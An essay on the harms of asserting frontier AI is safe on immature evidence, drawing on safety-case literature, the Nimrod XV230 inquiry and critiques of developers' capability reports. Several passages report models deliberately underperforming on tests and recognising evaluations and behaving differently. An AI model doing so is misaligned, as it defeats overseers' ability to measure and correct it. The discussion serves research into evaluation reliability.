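# The harms of asserting that AI is safe on immature evidence

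## What a safety claim is, and how weak evidence can make one harmful

A safety claim is a statement that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting, made to people who may act on it. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, make such claims when they release a model or answer a regulator's questions. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants make them too, but they have decades of operating experience and settled methods to support their claims, and AI developers have much less. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, found that computer scientists cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. The question is whether a developer, regulator or researcher does harm by making a safety claim before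 the methods that could establish it exist.

One way early safety claims can do harm is by misleading people. Most people who hear that a model is acceptably safe never see the tests, and they relax. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that invite this. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe it as a bureaucratic exercise in which the writers confirm what they set out to confirm. They credit current AI safety work with rigorous testing, but they think it could become the same kind of exercise. On this view, a weak claim can be worse than no claim, because without one a customer or an official would at least stay wary.

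The other answer is that early claims are useful because a developer who has to write out why a model is safe must state assumptions that would otherwise go unstated, and outsiders can then challenge them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Safety cases for frontier AI* and urge developers to start writing now. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such challenge. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on an argument that Google DeepMind had published about one of its models, and they found gaps that limit what a decision-maker could do with it. They could do so only because the company had published it. But Buhl and colleagues also tell decision-makers not to rely on these early documents until the methods are more robust, so their case for writing now depends on decision-makers following that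 advice. Hard data is scarce on either side, and they report little empirical evidence that such documents work in any industry, though most practitioners consider them effective.

### Claim, evidence and argument

The most demanding form of safety claim is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and car makers, hospitals and others later adopted them. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, which Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote for the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two.

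Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot but worries that it could help an amateur make a nerve agent. The company claims that the chatbot, offered through ordinary online accounts, gives an amateur no meaningful help. Its evidence is that the chatbot got 30 of 100 chemistry questions right, while graduate students averaged 60. The company argues that the questions cover the steps where amateurs get stuck, and that an amateur would need help at least as good as a graduate student's, which a chatbot scoring 30 can't give.

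The claim could be false even if the score is accurate. The questions might leave out the one step that stops most amateurs, or a better prompt might have produced 70 right answers. Engineers call such a doubt a defeater, meaning a reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or its evidence might not support it. The chatbot example is an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases for AI to take this form, but they also expected such arguments to stop working as models improve. Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards work, or that the model will not use its dangerous capabilities, and there is not yet a well-established method for supporting either argument.

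Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that defines unacceptable risk as at least a one in ten million chance per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The evidence includes test reports, expert opinion on which capabilities to fear, and findings from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. They offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. Still, it is hard to see how anyone would get from a set of chatbot tests to a figure like one in ten million without a very long argument.

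Developers publish two other kinds of document that readers can easily mistake for a safety case. A system card reports on a model's testing and safeguards and is published with the model. It can list fifty results without explaining what they show together. A risk report is a developer's account of the risks it sees and the evidence for them, and the developer doesn't have to conclude that the system is safe. The writer of a safety case does have to reach that conclusion, starting from the presumption that the system is unsafe. The distinction is less clear in practice. Buhl and colleagues remark that system cards arguably make inability arguments already. Those arguments are implicit, which makes them harder to criticize.

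Feakins and colleagues make the more basic complaint that AI safety cases rely too much on tests at the end of development. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and firing birds into it is one check among many. In the AI literature, they write, a system counts as safe because its developer cannot find problems with it at release. If they are right, the safety claim depends almost entirely on how good the developer is at finding problems. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that nobody can yet write full and correct safety cases for frontier AI. A high-assurance safety case, one strong enough to justify great confidence that the risk of catastrophe is very low, is therefore not yet possible.

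### What makes evidence immature

Immature evidence here means results from methods that nobody has yet shown to detect the danger in question. A smoke alarm manufacturer can test an alarm by lighting a fire under it. AI developers have few models known to be dangerous on which to try out a test, and hopefully none that pose the worst dangers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from AI scientists in several countries, concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A test score can make a model look safer than it is by being too high or too low, depending on what the test measures. Bengio and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions let models find right answers by shortcuts, which inflates a score for, say, truthfulness. They also note that models sometimes underperform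 on tests, which is known as sandbagging and deflates a score for, say, weapons knowledge.

A test can also work well under its own conditions and still be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can shift by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. A company could publish only one of the two numbers without saying anything false. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models, so a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have missed the change.

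The third difficulty, which has no real counterpart in smoke alarms, is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The paper also compared successive versions of three companies' models, and the newest version from each company scored highest.

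Li and colleagues measured only whether models can spot a test when asked. Findings differ on whether recognising a test changes how models behave. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed signs of this awareness in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases the model became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it, so its ordinary test results had looked better than they should. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. So a tester who learns that a model has recognised the test can't tell whether its results are reliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one third-party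 evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its claims) declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended, because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### A worked example: a test with an unknown miss rate

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates how much a weak test can mislead someone who reads its results honestly. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. The model passes a test that a safe model passes 95% of the time. How likely should the developer now think it is that the model is dangerous?

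The chance that a model that passes a safety test is dangerous depends on the test's miss rate, the share of dangerous models that pass. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and 760 of the 800 safe ones pass. If the test misses 10% of the dangerous models, 20 of them pass, so 20 of the 780 passing models are dangerous, or 2.6%. If it misses 80%, the share rises to 160 of 920, or 17.4%. For a miss rate of *m* and the same mix of models, the chance is 0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.76).

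| Miss rate | Dangerous models that pass (of 200) | Safe models that pass (of 800) | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 40 | 760 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 160 | 760 | 17.4% |
| 95% | 190 | 760 | 20.0% |

At a miss rate of 95% dangerous models pass exactly as often as safe ones, and the test has taught the developer nothing.

False assurance is more confidence in safety than the evidence warrants, held by someone who acts on it. A developer has it if it believes that 2.6% of the models it passes are dangerous (about one in 39) when the true figure is 17.4% (about one in six). The mistake lies in a miss rate that nobody measured. Nobody has lied, the model did pass, and the developer's arithmetic is right given what it believes about the test. A more careful developer might admit that it can't tell which of the two miss rates is true and give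 each even odds, which would put the chance of danger at 10.6%.

Repeating the test may not help much either. If a dangerous model passed because it recognised the test, it will probably pass again for the same reason, so ten passes would be only slightly stronger evidence of safety than one.

### From a claim to a harm

The first person to hear a safety claim is often someone inside the company, such as the manager who approves the release. She believes the 2.6% figure, so she cancels a second round of testing and lets the model work on the company's own code with less supervision. The claim then reaches a hospital that buys access to the model and stops having a nurse check its output. People further from the developer know less about the test. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers don't disclose much of what they learn from internal evaluations, so the hospital may hear that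 the model passed but never hear about the doubts. The claim does harm by leading people to drop precautions. The same wrong claim would have hurt far fewer patients if the hospital had kept the nurse's check.

All of this can happen in good faith. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case warn that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken the argument when developers write their own cases, and confirmation bias affects sincere people too.

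Safety-washing is different, though it can produce the same result. It means misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company prioritizes safety. Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022) proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing. His example was Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve in California. He wrote that the oil company spends little on the preserve but many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl acknowledged that greenwashing often does some good and that some of the people who do it sincerely care. He may not have been the first to use the word, since a commenter on his post remembered hearing it often among people working on AI ethics in 2018. Lizka Vaintrob described the harms of safety-washing in January 2023, and researchers have since tried to measure a version of it in safety benchmarks.

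The audience here is wider than for a safety case. Job applicants, customers and investors hear that a company puts safety first, and they believe it. Some go to work there or invest in it, and others stop asking awkward questions. Vaintrob's most worrying point is that a company that can win approval by looking safe has less reason to spend money on being safe. This would be so even if every individual statement were true, as long as the overall impression was false.

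Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term only when industry influence has caused a policy outcome that is against the public interest. They stress that plenty of industry influence is harmless or even desirable, since regulators need the industry's expertise. One mechanism of capture they list is information capture, in which companies shape what policymakers know.

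A safety claim could lead a legislator with few technical staff to believe that safety consists of the tests a developer describes. She might then write those tests into law, or decide that the company is handling safety well enough and write no law at all. Either way, the government would put off hiring people who could check. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the first route, in which large technology firms promote standards that mirror their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that rivals with different systems or fewer resources will struggle to comply. As with false assurance, nobody has to act corruptly, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that capture "need not be a corrupt" process. The developer's claim doesn't have to be false either, because a law that fixes one company's good tests in place could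 still serve that company better than the public.

It is less clear how much of this has happened. Most of the AI policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture at that point. Most feared weak regulation or none, whereas in the classic theory of capture, incumbents lobby for strict rules to keep newcomers out. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues studied news coverage around large international AI events. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports are good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but weaker evidence that the public ended up with a worse policy as a result, which is the other half of Wei and colleagues' definition.

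Buhl and colleagues think that requiring safety cases instead of setting fixed rules could make regulatory capture more or less likely. Lobbyists may find it easier to influence the drafting of a rule than the review of a single case. But the review depends on judgement, which leaves room for favouritism, and a regulator that doesn't have to work out for itself what good safety practice looks like may never learn to recognise it.

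## The Nimrod safety case and its failure

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, serial number XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet airliner, and XV230 had entered service in 1969. About eighteen months before the fire, the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. The company that wrote most of it had listed the hazard that later destroyed XV230, and the officials responsible for assessing that hazard had judged it tolerable.

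Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who later became a judge, led an independent inquiry into the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave also concluded that the crew would have lived if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care.

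The fire needed fuel and heat in the same place. Next to one of the Nimrod's fuel tanks was a dry bay, a compartment that should hold no fuel, and a very hot duct ran through it. Haddon-Cave thought that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and collected in the bay. The danger had built up over two decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original hot duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added a conditioning pack with its own duct in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

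BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That was a reasonable claim about the source of the fuel, since most of the wreckage disappeared and investigators worked from photographs and recording equipment. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot ducting started the fire, and a safety case for the Nimrod should have dealt with that ducting wherever the fuel came from.

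### How the hazard got through

British regulations required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001 and continued until March 2005, at a cost of more than £400,000, according to the passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases for its customer, the ministry's Nimrod project team, which managed the fleet. The team accepted BAE's work and carried out the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

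BAE left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some carrying both labels. For many of these hazards, it only vaguely recommended further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot ducting, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how much it had left unresolved.

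QinetiQ should have caught this. It sent a poorly briefed person to the critical meeting and later signed off BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave also faulted it for never clarifying its role. QinetiQ was independent in the sense that it hadn't written the document, but anyone reassured by its signature was relying on a review that had not happened.

The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge, and it didn't read BAE's reports carefully either. Haddon-Cave wrote that it had "outsourced its thinking". After accepting the reports, the team had to "sentence" the outstanding risks, which meant deciding how serious each one was and whether the RAF could accept it. This was another chance to recognise how serious H73 was, but the team rated it "Tolerable", which in Haddon-Cave's view it plainly was not.

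The writers of the safety case might also have learned the truth from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, or from an earlier failure. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, took part in writing the safety case, and that very few there knew it existed. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

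To explain these failings, Haddon-Cave pointed to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. To people who believe this, a safety case is a form to fill in, and an open hazard is an unfinished entry. The record supported this belief less than it seemed to. For roughly the first twenty of those years, the aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment, the most likely source of the fatal fuel. The RAF was also flying the fleet harder by the late 1990s, and the airframes were getting old.

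Cost-cutting and reorganisation made matters worse. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry's logistics organisation set out to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A report on the Nimrod that year had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Haddon-Cave's chapter on the period, posted by the veterans' association UKMAMS OBA, records that managers did not monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse past duct failures, both ordinary engineering tasks.

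Haddon-Cave said in his 2017 speech that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people. The Nimrod evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because confidence in the aircraft came before the safety case, and the RAF would probably have gone on flying it without one. Preparing the safety case took four years and wasted the best opportunity to find the fault. It also gave the fault an official rating, so an engineer who worried about the duct in 2005 would have had to argue against a completed assessment.

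### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks the problem is that people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes her as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases and puts this confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. An engineer arguing that the Nimrod was safe might find reassurance in its 30 years of flying, while one who had to explain how it could catch fire would more likely search the dry bay for places where fuel could reach something hot.

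Her working paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), starts from the observation that industries differ greatly in how they decide whether a risk is acceptable and in what evidence they require. Safety engineers argued about her view on a mailing list. In the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae reported her suggestion that the bias spreads to regulators, who adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. Another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), restated her claim that wrong verdicts of "safe" are less likely under a regime in which developers instead apply specific protective measures and tick them off.

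Such a rule might have helped XV230. The dry bay had no automatic fire suppression, and the safety case did not address its absence. If a regulation had required a suppression system in any compartment where fuel could meet a hot duct, an inspector would only have had to look to see that the bay did not comply, and thirty years of successful flying would not have excused it.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, was unconvinced and asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve designs in American civil aviation don't suffer from it "in spades". *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* also includes a more practical reply, from a participant who knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and under safety-case rules. This participant saw no systematic bias in the assessors. That is one person's experience,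 but it suggests that what the process is called may matter less than Leveson thinks.

Specialists who favour safety cases also take the objection about confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible criticism. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias. Some AI researchers now fear that writing safety cases will bias them in the same way.

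The Nimrod is the usual example for this argument. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little time making anything safe. Leveson's account fits the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" better than it fits the open hazards. BAE's staff had recorded a large number of these hazards, but the company kept quiet about them, and its customer and the adviser didn't read the reports. Confirmation bias may explain why nobody was curious, but it doesn't explain the concealment, and people can also fail to read a checklist.

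### Why Cullen and Haddon-Cave kept safety cases

In July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator submit a safety case. Until then, regulators had largely told operators what equipment and procedures to have, and an operator could meet every requirement without working out what could kill everyone on its own platform. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people in several industries to question design rules for this reason.

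A fixed rule can even make things worse. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) gives the example of a regulation on firefighting water that looked sensible, but crews would have done much better to concentrate the available water where it mattered. Under a safety case, the operator analyses its own hazards at the design stage and changes the design in response. Leveson's checklist works when its author foresaw the danger. Cullen's approach leaves the job of foreseeing danger to the people who know the installation, but they may not want to find hazards.

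Cullen saw that weakness himself when he later investigated the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. Haddon-Cave's speech recounts a railway inspector's testimony that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and a former inspector's complaint that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen did not want safety cases to become more bureaucratic, and thought they need not assess every individual risk in detail. Their purpose, in words that ONR, the British nuclear regulator, quotes in *Safety cases*, was to "encourage people to think as actively as they can to reduce risks".

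The problems Haddon-Cave found with safety cases in 2009 were already familiar, and he called for reform. He told the nuclear engineers that safety cases are "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the ministry keep the concept, shorten the documents, stop contractors from writing them, and give front-line maintainers and operators a major part in the work. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", to remind authors that they were managing risk and should not assume safety.

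The change of name was meant to change what the author sets out to show. Haddon-Cave shared the view of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety specialists at the University of York, that an author should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and should say what work remains. An author told to do this has a reason to write about H73. This partly answers Leveson's objection, though an author under pressure can claim that a risk is controlled as easily as that an aircraft is safe. The new wording also doesn't fix a problem Kelly had warned about, that teams too often lack anyone with the skill to challenge the assumptions in a safety case.

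The ministry adopted at least part of this. DE&S, its procurement body, says the Review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator for defence flying. The Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod, but keeps the term "safety case". Under the nuclear regulator's guide for inspectors, which has an appendix on the accident, a safety case should identify its areas of significant optimism, uncertainty or weakness, and make clear how the operator will deal with outstanding issues. A Nimrod safety case written to that standard would have had to identify its open hazards clearly.

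### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

The offshore record is the most encouraging evidence. Zotov says that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and have ceased since safety cases were introduced. This before-and-after comparison doesn't rule out luck or the effects of other changes in the industry over three decades. If such disasters struck at random, once every 20 years on average, 37% of all 20-year periods would pass without one, whatever the regulator did. Similarly, XV230 exploded with a safety case in place, but one accident can't show that aircraft with safety cases crash more often than aircraft without them.

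Better evidence would compare the number of accidents at similar installations with and without safety cases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little such evidence exists, and add that the nature of risk makes it hard to produce. Habli and colleagues observe that one could ask of any safety activity, not just safety cases, whether it is effective and worth the cost, and that for most activities nobody has answered.

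The remaining evidence is practitioners' mostly favourable opinions, for which Buhl and colleagues rely on research from 2017. A year later, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reported that little was still known about how safety experts saw the benefits and difficulties of assurance cases. It listed complaints from researchers and practitioners, including poor guidance on how to build a good argument and poor ways of expressing uncertainty. In *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, the Health Foundation describes safety cases as accepted best practice in Britain's safety-critical industries, and hopes they would get clinicians to think about risk in a more structured way and make implicit assumptions explicit.

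These opinions deserve some weight, since an engineer who has written ten safety cases may well remember a hazard that was found only because of writing one. But practitioners have also invested their careers in the method. The Nimrod's project team and adviser would probably have spoken well of their safety case in 2005, because they had not yet learned what it missed. We would expect the people who write and review safety cases to be about as satisfied with them whether or not they work.

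There is also no reliable way to determine how much confidence a given safety case deserves. Some researchers propose calculating it, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results when used by working engineers. Proponents usually offer an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, rather than a real test such as a controlled experiment or a study of past cases.

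### From aircraft to AI

In the usual process that Buhl and colleagues describe, a developer writes a safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a decision-maker receives it. The Nimrod's safety case nominally followed this process, with BAE as the writer, QinetiQ as the reviewer and the project team as the decision-maker. An AI company could fail in the same way. Its evaluator could sign after a slide presentation, its executives could assume that the evaluator had read the appendices, and the list of unresolved dangers could stay in a file that neither of them opened. Preventing this requires someone to read the document and ask how many hazards are still open, which takes no advance in AI research.

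AI companies can also argue from a good record. A new chatbot may have abilities or access to other systems that earlier models lacked, much as the Nimrod acquired refuelling equipment, and the earlier models' record is little evidence of what those additions could do. Yet if a company's chatbots have served millions of people for years without a catastrophe, its staff will naturally think of the next one as safe anyway.

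Haddon-Cave's remedy is harder to apply to AI. He wanted the regulator and the armed services to write the safety case instead of the manufacturer, with help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, because they knew how it behaved and would be on board if the analysis was wrong. Most proposals for AI have the developer write the case, which is closer to what the ministry did with BAE. The developer does know the most about the model, and few regulators have the staff to do the work. But the developer also has a product to sell, and the people most exposed to a mistake may be members of the public who have never used the product.

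The largest difference from AI is that the relevant engineering was already understood. Engineers in 2004 knew that fuel burns when it reaches a hot enough duct. They could inspect the bay, count past leaks, study the ducts that had failed and work out what would happen if leaking fuel touched one. The hazard was already listed as H73. This is why Haddon-Cave could say with confidence that competent work would have saved XV230, and why his reforms concentrate on who writes safety cases, who reads them and who takes responsibility for them.

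Nobody can say the same of a safety case for an advanced AI system. Honest, careful writers and thorough reviewers might still miss a danger because no available test can detect it. Under the nuclear regulator's guidance, a safety case may be mostly a statement of intentions and principles in the early stages of a design, but the owner needs fully developed arguments and evidence before the plant operates. An AI developer that releases a model based on immature tests is putting it into use with only an early-stage safety case.

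## Reports that rule out dangerous capabilities

Between 2024 and 2026, the safety claim AI developers made most often was that a new model could not do serious harm because it lacked the capability. Nobody could have defended the Nimrod in this way, by arguing that it was incapable of catching fire. Developers usually supported the claim with a published report on tests of the model.

If a report is right that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, it hardly matters whether the model's safeguards hold, because neither a user who gets past them nor a thief who copies the model gains anything dangerous. But the developer has to show that those capabilities are absent, and its evidence is that its testers did not find them.

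### A template for cyber risk

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lays out an inability argument about cyberattacks for a hypothetical model. It starts with the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks that claim step by step into narrower ones that test results can support.

The argument separates conventional cyberattacks, which people already carry out, from novel ones, which nobody has seen yet. A developer can't test a model for an attack that nobody has imagined, so it promises to watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. The argument therefore depends partly on the developer keeping these promises, even though it is supposed to rest on what the model cannot do.

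For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. It concentrates on the easiest attacks, since an AI model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. In the worked example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, and the target is critical national infrastructure such as the energy supply. The developer claims that the AI model would not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

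The developer can't test the analyst on a real power station, so it needs proxy tasks, which are exercises that are safe to run and should predict real ability. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player proves a security skill by finding a piece of text hidden in a practice system. The developer sets the pass mark by estimating how well non-experts and apprentices would do on the same exercises with only internet search. Most of the argument depends on this use of proxies, because a low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the exercises would also fail to help its user in a real attack.

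The developer then runs the tests and reports that the model stayed below the threshold. It also has to show that its testers drew out the model's full abilities, which researchers call elicitation. Testers who write poor prompts, or withhold tools that a real attacker would have, will underestimate those abilities. The model might also underperform on purpose. Goemans and colleagues recommend training the model further on examples of successful solutions, which should reveal abilities it was hiding, but they acknowledge that this can fail.

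Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters, or reasons the argument could fail. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may not know what to test. A hostile state may have better training data than the testers and draw out abilities the testers missed. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product even when monitoring reveals a new danger. Goemans and colleagues suggest remedies for several of these, such as outside checks on the choice of tasks and a pass mark low enough to leave a margin. They also assume, without evidence, that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and identified every major source of weak elicitation.

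They don't present the template as a guarantee of safety, only as a way to make developers' reasoning more rigorous.

### How confidence shrinks along the chain

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true once the developer has supported it, which they name as a limitation. A developer might be fairly sure of every step and still have much less reason to be sure of the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion needs five things to be true: the developer chose the right risk models, the exercises measure real skill, the pass marks are set correctly, the testers drew out the model's full ability, and nobody misread the results. If each is 95% likely and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

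| Claims that must all hold | Each 90% likely | Each 95% likely | Each 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 7 | 48% | 70% | 93% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this sort of calculation to one small piece of the cyber template, the promise that the company could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. To be 95% confident in the promise, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each of its seven components, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could honestly reach that level on such questions. When they tried made-up but less demanding figures, such as 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, overall confidence was about 20%. The full safety case has many more components.

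The 77% is confidence in the argument, so it does not imply a 23% chance that the model is dangerous. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is bad. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance of danger, and who thinks a failed argument is no evidence either way, would now put the chance at 20% of 23%, or 4.6%. That is well below 20%, but still far from ruling the danger out.

The claims may not be independent, but this matters less when all of them have to hold. If five claims are each 95% likely, the chance that all five hold ranges from 75%, if no two would ever fail together, to 95%, if they would all fail together. Dependence is a bigger problem when a developer offers two separate arguments, either of which would be enough alone. If the arguments are independent and each is 80% likely to be sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. If both rely on the same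 kind of test, a flaw in that test could ruin both, and that chance might be close to 80%. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) records a doubt of this kind about a safety case that grew out of Google DeepMind's inability argument, where two claims rest on the same proxy method.

### What the companies' reports left out

The first thorough public check of whether companies' reports contained such an argument came from an outsider, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported tests of biological and cyber capabilities in models including OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. He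 found that the companies usually gave the results and the conclusion without explaining how they got from one to the other.

OpenAI's report on o3 is the clearest example of the problem. The company ran four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, meaning it was becoming too easy to measure further progress. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It didn't explain what score would have changed that conclusion.

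The other biology reports had similar gaps. Google DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro but no human scores to compare them with. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 fell below its threshold for strong safeguards, but mostly did not explain what the pass marks on its tests meant or which tests led to this conclusion. Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable, but a less capable model could still be dangerous.

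OpenAI based its conclusion about cyber capabilities partly on the claim that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. But its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not define "sufficiently". Google DeepMind hadn't published a threshold either, but Stein-Perlman thought its cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its claim was true.

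He also found signs of weak elicitation. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks where METR, a third-party evaluator, had got 0.51 from an earlier Claude model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. Meta's testers scored 5% on one set of cyber exercises, and other researchers later got 100%. In a related post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he makes the same complaint about Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

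Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, because the companies published too little for a systematic study. Anthropic itself had noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The examples therefore don't show how large the typical error was, only that a result can change severalfold when someone runs or scores the same test differently. A reader who sees only one number can't know whether that has happened.

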